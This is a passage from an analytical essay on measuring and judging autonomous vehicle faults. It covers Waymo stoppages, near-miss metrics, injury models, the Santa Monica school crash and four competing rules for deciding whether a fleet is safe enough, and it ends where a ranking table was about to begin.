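It is reasonable to argue that stalled cars are more a nuisance than a danger. In almost all of Waymo's 1,593 stops, the car eventually drove itself away. Police reported no injuries in Wuhan, even though cars had stopped on expressways. NHTSA found no crash or injury when it examined Cruise's stranded cars. Cathy Chase, who leads Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety and wants tougher rules, said the failures had not yet led to "major" catastrophes. Human drivers also jam intersections when traffic lights go out, and San Francisco's congestion was bad enough that officials asked residents to stay at home. The ambulance might have lost some of its 40 minutes even without a Waymo in the way.

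I think that argument is right for a single car that waits two minutes on an ordinary street, but the documented delays show where it fails. A 40-minute wait for an ambulance is dangerous for anyone with a heart attack, a stroke or severe bleeding, and the absence of a known death is weak evidence that the delays were harmless. Even if none of the roughly 50 incidents that San Francisco's firefighters reported in 2023 had seriously harmed anyone, by the rule of three the rate of serious harm in such incidents could still be as high as 6%. Harm from a delay is also hard to recognize, because if a patient dies after an ambulance arrives late, the death certificate will give the illness as the cause.

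Mass stoppages are worse than the same number of single ones because of when they happen. A fleet is most likely to stall in power cuts, storms and huge crowds, which is also when emergency crews are busiest and have the fewest clear roads. On Oak Street, a Waymo blocked one of the few lanes that the flood had left open.

Fire departments and ambulance services log when a crew sets out and when it arrives, and robotaxi companies log where each car stopped and for how long. Matching these records would show how many emergency trips stalled cars delayed, and by how many minutes. Neither San Francisco nor Waymo has published such a comparison.

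## Measuring a fault before it injures anyone

A fault can put people at risk many times before it injures anyone. If one bad left turn in 1,000 ends in a collision, most of the evidence about the fault comes from the other 999. Engineers can measure how close each event came to a crash, replay it in simulation and estimate how badly someone would have been hurt. These methods all require assumptions that a simple crash count doesn't.

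### How close was it?

Time to collision (TTC) is the time left before two road users would hit each other if both kept their current speed and direction. Post-encroachment time (PET) is the time between one road user leaving the place where their paths cross and the other arriving there.

Suppose a taxi has stopped partway through a left turn with its last 2.25 meters still in an oncoming lane. A car is approaching at 20 meters per second (45 mph) from 60 meters away, so the TTC is 3.0 seconds. A second later it is 2.0 seconds, and the taxi pulls away at 2 meters per second squared. For the first 0.7 seconds the taxi is still too slow to clear the lane in time without speeding up further, and the TTC falls to 1.3 seconds. After that the vehicles are no longer on a collision course and the TTC is undefined, so the minimum for the encounter is 1.3 seconds. Measured from when the car was 60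 meters away, the taxi's rear leaves the lane at 2.5 seconds and the car passes at 3.0 seconds, so the PET is 0.5 seconds.

*From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) explains that software can calculate time to collision (TTC) during an encounter and use it to prevent a crash. Observed post-encroachment time (PET) can be measured only after the encounter ends, so it is useful for counting near misses but not for preventing a crash in that encounter.

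Both measures depend on what the other driver does. If the oncoming driver brakes gently, at 3 meters per second squared, from 40 meters away, the PET rises from 0.5 to about 0.95 seconds. The near miss then looks about half as serious, although the taxi drove just as badly. A fault that other drivers usually compensate for can therefore look mild, even though a driver who is looking at a phone may not brake in time.

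TTC is also a poor measure of phantom braking, because two cars traveling at the same speed have no TTC, however close together they are. In the earlier example of a taxi that brakes for no reason at 65 mph, the TTC one second after braking starts is 4.9 seconds, but the driver behind, who takes 2.0 seconds to react, will hit the taxi 2.7 seconds from that moment. Versions of TTC that account for acceleration reduce this error.

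Nobody has found a reliable way to convert these times directly into crash risk. According to *Simulating the Unseen* (2025), researchers disagree on where between 1.0 and 2.5 seconds a TTC becomes dangerous, and many encounters below 1.5 seconds end safely. The paper concludes that near-miss measures are reliable for ranking events by severity but not for estimating absolute risk.

Ranking is still useful for judging a repair. Suppose 40 of a fleet's last 100,000 left turns before an update had a PET below one second, and 20 of the next 100,000 did. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large drop, so the update probably helped, even if neither version caused a crash. The comparison only works if the turns before and after the update were similar and the company measured them the same way.

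### Extending near misses to a crash rate

Traffic researchers also use extreme value methods to try to estimate absolute risk. They treat a crash as a near miss whose time to collision (TTC) fell to zero. Engineers use the same mathematics to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels.

*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers record the minimum time to collision (TTC) in each conflict and reverse its sign, so that more dangerous conflicts have higher values. They fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the most dangerous conflicts, then extend the curve to a TTC of zero, the point of collision, to estimate the probability of a crash. Multiplying this probability by the number of near misses in a year gives the expected number of crashes.

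If a near miss is any event with a TTC below *u* seconds, its probability of becoming a crash is (1 + *ξu*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*). The scale *σ* measures how spread out the near misses are, and the shape *ξ* how quickly the tail dies away. Researchers choose the values of *σ* and *ξ* that make the observed near misses most likely. For illustration, the table uses a threshold *u* of 1.5 seconds and a scale *σ* of 0.4.

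| Shape *ξ* | Events below 0.9 seconds, per 100 near misses | Chance that a near miss becomes a crash |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 20 | 1 in 110 |
| −0.2 | 17 | 1 in 1,000 |
| −0.3 | 14 | Zero |

In a sample of 100 near misses, the number in the middle column can easily vary by four by chance, so a sample that size is too small to distinguish between these curves. Yet the crash rates they imply range from zero to nine per 1,000 near misses. An estimate of this kind needs many hundreds of near misses and should be reported with a wide margin of error.

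It also works only if crashes are more extreme versions of near misses. This is plausible for left turns, where a slightly shorter gap or a slower reaction turns a near miss into a collision. It is much less plausible for closed freeway lanes. A taxi can drive past a row of cones 20 times without coming near anyone, and the first low TTC may come when a worker steps out from behind a truck, so there would be no earlier near misses from which to estimate the risk of a crash.

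The near misses must also be roughly independent, and the conditions that produced them must still apply. A new software release or a move to a city with faster roads can change the tail of the distribution. The sample must include distracted drivers, because they are the most likely to turn a bad maneuver into a crash. The conflicts in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction* came from simulated traffic, so the accuracy of its result is limited by how realistically the simulated drivers behaved.

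### Building a catalogue of dangerous situations

Engineers can also create dangerous situations themselves. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo tests its software against other people's surprising actions, such as running a red light at speed. Its engineers first list the combinations of road user types, maneuvers, road features and traffic signals that could produce a conflict. They check the list against databases of human crashes and recordings of near-crashes, and consider complications such as a blocked view, a steep slope or a low sun. If a test car meets something on the road that isn't on the list, they add it.

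Staff act out most cases on a closed track, using mannequins where real pedestrians would be in danger, and record what the car's sensors detect. A simulator then feeds the recordings to each new version of the software. Engineers can alter another vehicle's speed or position to make a case harder. If a case is too dangerous to stage, for example because the vehicles would be moving too fast, they generate the sensor data artificially. Freeway tests therefore probably depend more on artificial data than city tests do.

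Waymo requires its software to do at least about as well as a model of an attentive human driver in each group of similar cases, on both collisions and likely serious injuries. Testing by group makes it easier to notice a bad fault in one group even when the overall average is good.

However, these tests leave out much of what goes wrong in phantom braking and stalling. They cover only conflicts that another road user starts, and Waymo uses other methods to find faults that begin with its own car. The collision count excludes impacts to the car's rear and any collision while it is stationary, although the injury count includes them. If the car swerves or stops to avoid one vehicle and a third vehicle then hits it, the tests don't count that collision.

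They can't produce a crash rate either, because Waymo does not weight the cases by how often they happen. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) shows how to get such weights from records of ordinary driving. Its records contain 173,592 lane changes in which the gap between the vehicles was closing, over about 1.3 million miles, or one every 7.6 miles.

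Simulating lane changes in their natural proportions would waste nearly all the computing time on safe ones. The researchers therefore make dangerous cases more common and scale the results back down. Suppose a simulator makes abrupt lane changes 10,000 times as common as they are on the road, and they cause 500 crashes in 100,000 simulated lane changes. Each simulated crash counts as one ten-thousandth of a real one, so the true rate is one in 2 million lane changes, or about one every 15 million miles. If abrupt lane changes are actually twice as common as estimated from the records, the crash rate is also twice as high.

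### What simulated drivers get wrong

If a simulator replays recorded traffic exactly, the other drivers can't react to changes in what the taxi does. When the taxi brakes at a point where it didn't brake in the recording, the car behind drives into it. Engineers therefore need to model how that driver would respond. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes modeling other road users over long periods as difficult. Waymo limits the problem by modeling only the short time after a human test driver takes over, to find out what the car would have done without the takeover.

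For phantom braking, the result depends almost entirely on how the simulation models the driver behind. In the 65 mph example, a driver who always reacts in 1.4 seconds instead of 2.0 would never hit the taxi, and the fault would look harmless. So the simulation should cover the full range of human reactions and following distances, including drivers who tailgate or aren't looking at the road.

Long events are even harder to simulate. During the two minutes that a Waymo was stopped on US 101, four vehicles passed it safely and a fifth driver hit a pickup truck. A simulation that modeled every driver as average would probably have shown all five vehicles passing safely.

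### From speed to injury

A near miss also needs a weight for the harm it could have caused. Researchers usually start from delta-v, the change in a vehicle's speed during an impact. When two vehicles collide in line, each one's delta-v is their closing speed multiplied by *m*₂/(*m*₁ + *m*₂), where *m*₁ is its own mass and *m*₂ is the other vehicle's. If a taxi hits a stationary car of the same weight, each changes speed by half the taxi's original speed. If a 20-tonne truck hits a stationary 2.3-tonne taxi, the taxi's speed changes by about 90% of the truck's original speed.

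*Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) gives Joksch's rule for the probability that a collision between two vehicles kills someone. That probability is roughly (Δ*v*/71)⁴, with delta-v in miles per hour.

| Taxi hits a stationary car of equal weight at | Delta-v | Probability of a death |
|---|---|---|
| 15 mph | 7.5 mph | 1 in 8,000 |
| 34 mph | 17 mph | 1 in 300 |
| 65 mph | 32.5 mph | 1 in 23 |

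By this rule, a collision at 65 mph is about 350 times as likely to kill as one at 15 mph.

For injuries, researchers fit the S-shaped curve *P* = 1/(1 + e^(−(*a* + *b*Δ*v*))) to records of real crashes. *Momentum-Based Access and Speed Control for Improved Safety in Heterogeneous Road Networks* (2025) uses separate curves for frontal and rear-end crashes and for each level of the Maximum Abbreviated Injury Scale (MAIS), on which 1 is minor and 5 is life-threatening. With illustrative values of −6 for *a* and 0.14 for *b*, the probability of serious injury rises from 0.7% in the table's first row to 19% in its last. This 27-fold increase is much smaller than the increase for deaths, so the weight given to speed depends on which harm the assessor measures.

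The curves are also less reliable for the most violent crashes. Above a delta-v of 85 km/h (53 mph), the curve for injuries of any severity is no longer consistent with the curves for severe injuries.

Waymo applies thresholds to these probabilities to count serious injury events. Kusano and colleagues count a simulated collision between vehicles if someone has at least a 5% chance of an injury of MAIS level 3 or above. The threshold is 10% for adult pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. It is lower for child pedestrians, at 1.5%, because the injury curves don't account for age and children are likely to be hurt worse.

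A collision is also harder to avoid at high speed, even when the time to collision (TTC) is the same. Suppose two cars are each one second from hitting a stationary vehicle, one at 15 mph and the other at 65, and each takes half a second to start braking at 8 meters per second squared. The slower car stops with half a meter to spare, while the faster one hits at 55 mph. A count that weights both events equally therefore understates the danger on freeways.

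### The child in Santa Monica

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes a crash in Santa Monica on the morning of January 23, 2026. An empty Waymo had just dropped off a passenger at an elementary school and turned onto the next street, where five vehicles were waiting at a stop sign in the opposite lane. A 9-year-old girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly in front of it, emerging from behind a large SUV. The Waymo braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance to take her to the hospital.

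In *A commitment to transparency and road safety*, Waymo says its car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting a pedestrian. According to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car has 82% less kinetic energy at 6 mph than at 14 mph. If the car and the human driver both braked at 8 meters per second squared, the car would have had to start braking only about a quarter of a second earlier to produce the whole difference in speed.

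The model driver, NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict"), has a reaction time that depends on how suddenly the danger develops. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) explains that it then brakes increasingly hard, up to a maximum. In Waymo's catalogue tests, engineers also make the model swerve left and right, and keep the best of the three results. This is a demanding standard, because no human driver is always attentive or always picks the best way to swerve. In reconstructions of fatal crashes that another road user started, NIEON reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%.

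But Waymo built the model and decides how fast its simulated driver reacts. Kusano and colleagues explain that changing one number in the reaction formula makes this driver quicker or slower, and that Waymo uses a quicker one for pedestrians than for vehicles. The company's post on the crash reports the result, 14 mph, but not the inputs, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation. I think the result is still reasonable evidence that the car responded well once it could detect the child, since the car slowed by at least 11 mph in a very short distance.

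The comparison starts both drivers at 17 mph, so it can't show whether that was a sensible speed beside a school. But the effect of a different starting speed is easy to estimate, because braking equally hard over the same distance always takes the same amount off the square of a car's speed. The Waymo slowed from 17 to 6 mph, which took off 17² − 6² = 253, enough to stop a car from 15.9 mph. The model driver slowed from 17 to 14 mph, which took off 17² − 14² = 93, enough to stop a car from only 9.6 mph.

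| Speed before the child appears | Impact with the Waymo's braking | Impact with the model driver's braking |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops in time | 11.5 mph |
| 11 mph | Stops in time | 5 mph |

On these figures, the Waymo would have stopped in time if it had been going 2 mph slower. A human driver who had slowed to 11 mph because of the children would have hit the girl about as gently as the Waymo did, even with a slower reaction. The real results at lower speeds would be slightly better than the table shows, because a slower car covers less ground before its brakes come on. It would also arrive later, when the girl might already have crossed.

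The Waymo was well within the 25 mph speed limit at the scene, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier, less than two seconds' driving. NTSB's preliminary account does not give the car's speed inside that zone.

Starting the comparison earlier might also favor Waymo. If human drivers usually pass that spot at 25 mph on school mornings, the Waymo drove more carefully than they do both before and after the girl appeared. A fair test would measure human drivers' speeds on the same street at drop-off time, but nobody has published such measurements.

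Federal investigators are looking at the car's approach as well as its braking. NHTSA opened investigation PE26001 on January 28 with *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) to assess whether the car was cautious enough given the time of day and the presence of children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles. The agency is also examining how the system is meant to behave around schools, whether it obeys school speed limits, and what the car did after the impact. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) mentioned the case on November 9 but reported no outcome.

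The NTSB is investigating separately and had not determined a probable cause when it published its preliminary account in March. It is also investigating incidents in which Waymo cars passed school buses in Austin, including one on January 12, two months after the company finished its software fix.

### What videos and press counts can prove

Most dangerous maneuvers are never investigated, and outsiders learn of them from passengers' phones and local records. In June 2026, CNN (2026) reported that it had found hundreds of incidents in which Waymos mishandled everyday situations, based on calls for service, police reports and city council meetings. One Waymo drove on the wrong side of the road in Austin, and another drove onto light rail tracks in Phoenix with a passenger inside. SFist's *As Waymo works to solve problems it creates new ones* (2026) reports that CNN also used lawsuits, complaints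 to cities and social media videos. In one lawsuit, a cyclist alleges that she suffered brain and spinal injuries after colliding with Waymos that were blocking a bike lane.

A clear video can prove that a fault exists, even if the fleet's crash record is excellent. The video of the Waymo that stopped across a Phoenix road also shows the lanes, the traffic and how other drivers responded. There was no crash report, and one would have left out these details. But a video can't show what the software detected or predicted, so it rarely reveals the cause.

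One incident can also lead investigators to many more. NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation in October 2025 after a media report about a Waymo that drove around a stopped bus while children were getting off. Austin's school district eventually documented 19 violations, and Atlanta's public schools recorded six. In a fleet that drives millions of miles a week, a fault that someone films has probably also occurred when no one was filming.

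These sources can't show how often a fault happens. CNN described its findings as "just a snapshot" and noted that uneventful rides don't go viral. Waymo completes more than half a million rides a week, or about 26 million a year. If the records included 500 incidents from one year, the recorded rate would be one incident per 52,000 rides. If they included only one in every 100 incidents, the true rate would be one per 520 rides.

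People film robotaxis because they are robotaxis, and they are more likely to share the videos after a week of bad headlines. Few people film a human driver crossing a double yellow line, so there is no comparable figure for human drivers. Companies also select their evidence. Waymo gave CNN clips of its cars swerving at the last second to avoid people, which show that the cars can do this but not how often they fail to.

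Researchers could estimate how many incidents go unrecorded by comparing two separate lists. Suppose police reports contain 60 incidents in a city, passenger videos show 40, and six appear in both. The videos then show 10% of the incidents police reported. If the lists are independent, the videos also show about 10% of all incidents, so the total is about 400. But dramatic incidents are more likely to appear on both lists, which would make the estimate too low.

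A complete set of crash reports covers crashes whether or not anyone filmed them. Understanding AI used such reports to review 78 serious crashes. But official files can have gaps. The Frisc found that Waymo's reports to California's DMV omitted a six-car pileup in January 2025 that killed a man and his dog. No such file exists for near misses, and a bill that would have required companies to report them failed in Arizona.

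### What companies publish and what an assessor would need

To judge a particular fault, an outside assessor would need much more detail than Waymo's published crash counts provide.

| Question about a fault | What is usually public | What an assessor would need |
|---|---|---|
| How often does it happen? | Crashes and total miles | Encounters and failures for each software version |
| How close did it come to a crash? | Scattered videos and complaints | Minimum TTC, PET and speed for every encounter |
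| How badly could it end? | Injuries in actual crashes | Impact speeds from simulation, with the driver model and its settings |
| Was the car careful beforehand? | A speed just before impact, in some cases | Speed and surroundings from well before the hazard appeared |

NHTSA asked Waymo for much of this after the Santa Monica crash. It asked how many times each car had driven through a school zone and how often it had picked up or dropped off passengers in one. It requested video starting 30 seconds before contact, matched with the path the software had planned and the movements it had predicted for other people. It also requested every related test and simulation, including the criteria Waymo used to judge the results. Waymo's answers are blank in the public copy of its reply.

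Some of that secrecy is reasonable, since the videos show children and the planned paths could help competitors. An assessor could examine both in confidence. Companies have less reason to withhold how many school zones, closed lanes and stopped school buses their cars encountered, because those counts reveal almost nothing about how the software works.

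## How much a fault should count in a verdict on safety

Two people can agree on how often a fleet's cars enter closed lanes and how much harm that could cause, yet disagree about whether the fleet is safe enough, because they use different rules to decide. Some people judge a fleet by the total harm it causes, some by its known defects, some by the company's written argument for its safety, and some by whether its cars behave as a careful driver would.

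### Total harm compared with human drivers

Under the total-harm rule, a fleet is acceptable if it injures and kills fewer people per mile than human drivers would. Engineers call this a positive risk balance. In 2017, a German government ethics commission made it a condition for licensing automated cars, and the German car industry has since treated it as its main goal, according to Koopman and Widen's *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024).

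The best argument for this rule is that delay leads to more deaths. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, compared allowing automated cars onto the roads once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. In its models, waiting did not save lives in the long term under any conditions, and under some it led to more than half a million additional deaths. More recent advocates agree. Zipper quotes The Economist's view that robotaxis "are almost certainly saving lives" and a neurosurgeon's claim in The New York Times that there is a "public health imperative" to expand them.

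Based on Waymo's figures, human drivers would have roughly 50 more injury crashes a month than its fleet if they took over all of the 17 million miles it drove each month in early 2026. Grounding the fleet would add fewer crashes than that, because many of those miles are empty trips between passengers.

RAND's 10% threshold is hard to apply to deaths. Showing a 10% improvement takes about 20 billion miles, roughly four times as many as showing a 20% one, and Waymo would need about a century to drive that far at its early 2026 mileage. Kalra and Groves compared releasing the cars with holding them back, but a company can often repair one fault, or avoid one kind of road, while the rest of its service continues. So although the harm from delay is a strong reason not to ground a good fleet, it does little to justify leaving a known fault alone.

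### Known defects

Under the defect rule, a company must fix a dangerous fault that keeps recurring, however safe its fleet is on average. US recalls work largely this way. NHTSA can act against a defect that poses an "unreasonable risk" to safety. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) write that the relevant factors include the severity and likelihood of harm, the product's usefulness, and whether a different design could feasibly remove the risk. Regulators usually apply this test to one feature at a time. Koopman and Widen also point out that NHTSA has not historically weighed a vehicle's overall risk against that of human drivers.

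In March 2026, NHTSA escalated an investigation into how Tesla's Full Self-Driving performs in glare, dust and other conditions that reduce visibility. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, among about 2.4 million cars. The agency did not compare the crashes with miles driven or with an average crash rate. But it doesn't act on every known fault, and it closed its phantom braking investigation without a recall because it judged the hazard to be low.

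California's DMV did not have to show that Waymo crashed more often than human drivers before it declared the company's freeway driving an imminent hazard.

One argument for the defect rule is that a good record doesn't excuse a particular wrong. Koopman and Widen write that a person who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide." Another, more practical argument is that a fault every car shares is often easy to fix, because one software update can reach the whole fleet.

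The rule can miss bad driving that has no single cause. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines a city where every car drives like an average 18-year-old. The roads could become more dangerous even though regulators had no specific defect to recall. Detecting that would require comparing total harm.

### A written case for safety

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in particular conditions. The safety-case rule requires a company to make that argument before it puts its cars on the road and to keep it valid afterwards.

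Three engineering standards cover different parts of this work. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a failed sensor or a software bug. ISO 21448 covers cars that work as designed but whose design isn't good enough for the situation. It calls this a "functional insufficiency", the same term NHTSA used in July 2026 for driverless cars' failures at emergency scenes. A car that follows its programming and drives between cones into a closed lane may have the same problem. UL 4600 covers the whole vehicle and its support systems, and it counts losses other than injuries, such as property damage. It also strongly recommends adding up the risks from all hazards, so that many small risks aren't overlooked.

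A company cannot determine from any of this how much risk is too much. ISO 26262 defines unreasonable risk in terms of society's moral concepts. *Risk Management Core* (2023) concludes that developers need explicit acceptance criteria, because some risk remains even when a car behaves as specified.

Waymo's hazard review before each release is a version of this approach. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) also describes monitoring the cars after release to check whether they meet the standards on which the approval relied. A safety case is especially useful because it can cover a hazard before a fleet has any record. Its weakness is that the company writes it, and UL 4600 lets the company define what "safe" means. Waymo validated its school-bus repair itself, but its cars kept driving past stopped buses. A safety case therefore needs claims that evidence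 from the road can refute, such as a maximum failure rate at lane closures.

The United Nations took this approach in its first rules on fully driverless cars, which its vehicle standards forum adopted on June 24, 2026. Manufacturers must present a safety case, run a safety management system and monitor their cars after deployment, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the draft emphasized the safety case rather than a single performance figure.

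UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but at least part of the package will take longer. The package contains a UN Regulation, provisionally numbered 185, and a global technical regulation. In a notice dated July 30, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries in its 1958 vehicle agreement six months to object to the UN Regulation. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The United States supported the package but does not belong to the 1958 agreement. The global technical regulation will bind manufacturers there only if NHTSA writes it into US rules.

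### The conduct of a careful driver

Under the careful-driver rule, an assessor judges how a car behaved, whether or not anyone was hurt. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles under which automated cars are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It also requires the principles to aim for better road safety overall, which is a version of the total-harm rule. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the UN's draft had similar wording in January.

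This is a higher standard than the average human driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. It also applies to dangerous driving that has caused no harm so far. *Five Rules of the Road for Automated Vehicle Success* argues that a car should not drive recklessly even if it is "good (or lucky) enough" to avoid most crashes it would be blamed for.

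Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026) is sympathetic to this standard but considers four objections:

- Developers need to know in advance what counts as careful. Otherwise critics can treat every crash as proof that the car should have been more cautious.
- The explanations companies give after incidents may harden into rules that make them liable, so they may avoid busy places altogether.
- Investigators would demand a detailed account of a machine's decisions that no human driver could give.
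- A higher standard delays deployment, which leaves more of the driving to dangerous humans.

The newsletter rejects the third objection because investigators would examine human drivers' thoughts if they could. It finds the fourth objection the hardest to dismiss, but notes that this objection could justify deploying any car that beats the average, however badly that car drives around children.

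One proposed compromise would require companies to meet strict requirements in places where the need for caution is obvious in advance, such as school zones during school hours and active construction sites. Elsewhere, companies would have to disclose what the car detected and did, and regulators would promise not to treat every bad outcome as proof of fault. The strict requirements would suit closed freeway lanes, because cones and signs mark the danger. They would do less about phantom braking, which can happen almost anywhere.

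### Koopman's objection to relying on the average

Koopman accepts that driverless cars should be at least as safe as human drivers on average, but argues that this isn't enough. In his thought experiment, every car in the United States becomes driverless and annual road deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000. But all 10,000 victims are children in school crosswalks, hit by cars that were speeding through red lights. Koopman expects the public would reject this, despite the 30,000 lives saved.

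Koopman calls such a pattern a "risk hot spot" and proposes a set of minimum requirements instead of a single score. A fleet should match human drivers on average, have no unresolved safety defects, not substantially increase the danger to any identifiable group, and not drive in ways that could make a human driver lose their license. A fleet that fails any one of these requirements is unacceptable, however well it does on the others. Koopman borrows this approach from the economist Herbert Simon, who called it "satisficing".

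One reply is that actual fleets are very unlike the one in the example. Waymo's injury crashes involving pedestrians have fallen even more than its injury crashes overall. Koopman himself says he doesn't expect his scenario to happen and uses it only to show that the total can't be the only thing that matters.

Koopman also often predicts what the public will accept, which is different from showing what is right. In *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, for example, he predicts that after each dramatic crash people will ask whether a human driver would have done better. They may well ask that, but a policy that follows their reaction could still lead to more deaths. His point about who gets hurt is harder to answer, because pedestrians could be harmed for the benefit of other people. Koopman and Widen quote the researcher Noah Goodall, who doubts that a car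 that kills 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians would be acceptable.

The most important reply to Koopman is that banning the cars in his example would return road deaths to 40,000 a year. It would be better to keep the cars away from schools until engineers had stopped them from running red lights. His requirements are therefore more convincing as reasons to repair or restrict a fleet than as reasons to remove it from the road.

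People also disagree about how much safer than human drivers the cars should be. Koopman and Widen cite work by Liu, Yang and Xu, who found that people might tolerate self-driving cars that are four to five times as safe as human drivers, but would broadly accept them only if they were about 100 times as safe. By its own comparison, Waymo has 5.6 times fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

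### Severity, exposure and controllability

ISO 26262 has a method for weighing a single hazard. As *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains, engineers give it three grades:

- Severity runs from S0, for no injuries, to S3, for fatal ones.
- Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and measures how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous.
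- Controllability runs up to C3 and measures how hard it would be for an average driver to avoid the harm.

They then look up the combination in a table, part of which appears in *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020). If no grade is zero, adding the three numbers gives the same result. A total of 10 requires the strictest safety measures, level D. Totals of 9, 8 and 7 give levels C, B and A, and anything lower needs only ordinary quality control.

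Needless hard braking on a busy freeway could kill a motorcyclist behind the car (S3), and cars are often in such traffic (E4). If a supervising driver can easily cancel the braking by pressing the accelerator (C1), the total is 8, or level B. With nobody at the wheel, the controllability rating rises to C3 and the total to 10, or level D.

The method is less useful for driverless cars because almost every hazard gets C3, so the grade doesn't distinguish a stalled taxi that other drivers can easily avoid from a taxi speeding toward a road worker who can't see it.

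The other grades have problems too. In the standard's guidance, a situation that most drivers meet less than once a year gets the low exposure grade E1. But if each car in a fleet of 4,000 meets a situation once a year, the fleet meets it about 11 times a day. The method also grades one car at a time, although a shared fault can stop a hundred cars at once. And its severity grades cover only injuries, so a fault that makes a car block an ambulance without touching anyone may get S0.

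*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures to supplement controllability. "Transferability" is the car's ability to switch to a backup system and reach a safe state in time, without creating new hazards. "Predictability" is how well other road users can anticipate the car's actions before they have to react. Phantom braking would score badly on predictability even when it broke no traffic law.

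They grade transferability from T0, the best, to T3, and compare what the car was designed to do with what it can achieve in a particular place. Suppose a car merits T1 because it can pull onto a shoulder. Where a freeway has no shoulder, as at the site of the US 101 stop, the car may be able to stop only in its lane, which might merit T2. If the gap is one grade, the company should qualify its claim, test further or keep its cars off that stretch. If the gap is two grades, the claim is invalid there unless the company changes the design or the operating domain. These proposals are not part of the standard, and three of the six authors work for the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics.

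### Six questions about a fault

ISO 26262's grades leave out much of what makes a fleet's faults different from one car's. These questions cover more of it:

1. **How bad is the worst plausible outcome?** This means what could realistically happen, not the worst that has happened so far.
2. **How often does the situation arise?** The answer should cover the whole fleet and include how often the cars get it wrong.
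3. **Does every car share the fault?** If so, one trigger can affect many cars at once, and past miles may say little about the next bad day.
4. **Has it come back after a repair?** If it has, the company may not understand the cause, and its next repair deserves less trust.
5. **Who bears the risk, and did they agree to it?** Passengers choose to ride in a robotaxi, but road workers don't choose to have one drive past them. Human drivers endanger road workers without their consent too, so the comparison should be with the risk workers already face.
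6. **Would a limit on where or when the cars drive remove it?** If a cheap limit would work, it is hard to justify tolerating the fault.

The first two questions give an estimate of the expected harm. The next two affect how far to trust that estimate, and the last two help decide what to do about it.

### A hypothetical fleet with one bad fault

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fleet drives 100 million miles a year, 5 million of them on freeways. It encounters 10,000 freeway lane closures and wrongly enters one in 200, while human drivers would enter one in 10,000. One entry in 50 kills a road worker.

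| Per year | Human drivers | Hypothetical fleet |
|---|---|---|
| People injured | 400 | 80 |
| Deaths outside closed lanes | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Entries into closed lanes | 1 | 50 |
| Road workers killed there | 0.02 | 1 |
| All deaths | 1.22 | 1.3 |

The fleet injures 80% fewer people, but this one fault causes as many deaths as the fleet otherwise prevents. The operator might not know this, because even at this level of danger the fleet would have more than a one-in-three chance of going a year without killing a worker.

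| Rule | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Total harm | Passes on injuries and is about level with human drivers on deaths |
| Known defects | Must repair the fault or stop the entries, whatever the totals are |
| Safety case | Fails on freeways if the company claimed a much lower failure rate; may pass in cities |
| Careful driver | Fails at closed lanes, even when they are empty; may pass elsewhere |

Suppose the operator can carry on, keep its cars off freeways, or ground the whole fleet. Human drivers would take over any miles the fleet gives up. On the freeway miles, they would injure five people, compared with one for the fleet, and kill 0.03 people outside closed lanes.

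| Choice | People injured per year | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on everywhere | 80 | 1.3 |
| Keep off freeways | 84 | 0.3 |
| Ground the fleet | 400 | 1.2 |

Here all four rules support keeping the cars off freeways until the fault is fixed. The restriction prevents about one death a year but causes four more injuries, whereas grounding the fleet would cause 320 more injuries and save hardly anyone.

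The rules give different answers if the fault is less deadly. If only one entry in 500 killed a worker, the restriction would prevent about one death every 13 years but lead to roughly 50 injuries over that time. A supporter of the total-harm rule could reasonably let the cars stay on freeways while engineers worked on a repair. The cars would still fail the careful-driver rule, because they would still drive through cones 50 times a year.

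The choice therefore depends on how often an entry kills someone, which nobody would know. Even after 50 entries without a collision, the collision rate could still be as high as 6% per entry by the rule of three, well above both of the rates considered. When the evidence is this weak and a restriction has only minor drawbacks, it makes sense to impose it before measuring the risk.

### Ranking the four fault modes

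The table applies the six questions to the actual record. M marks an answer that rests on published counts, and J marks a judgment.

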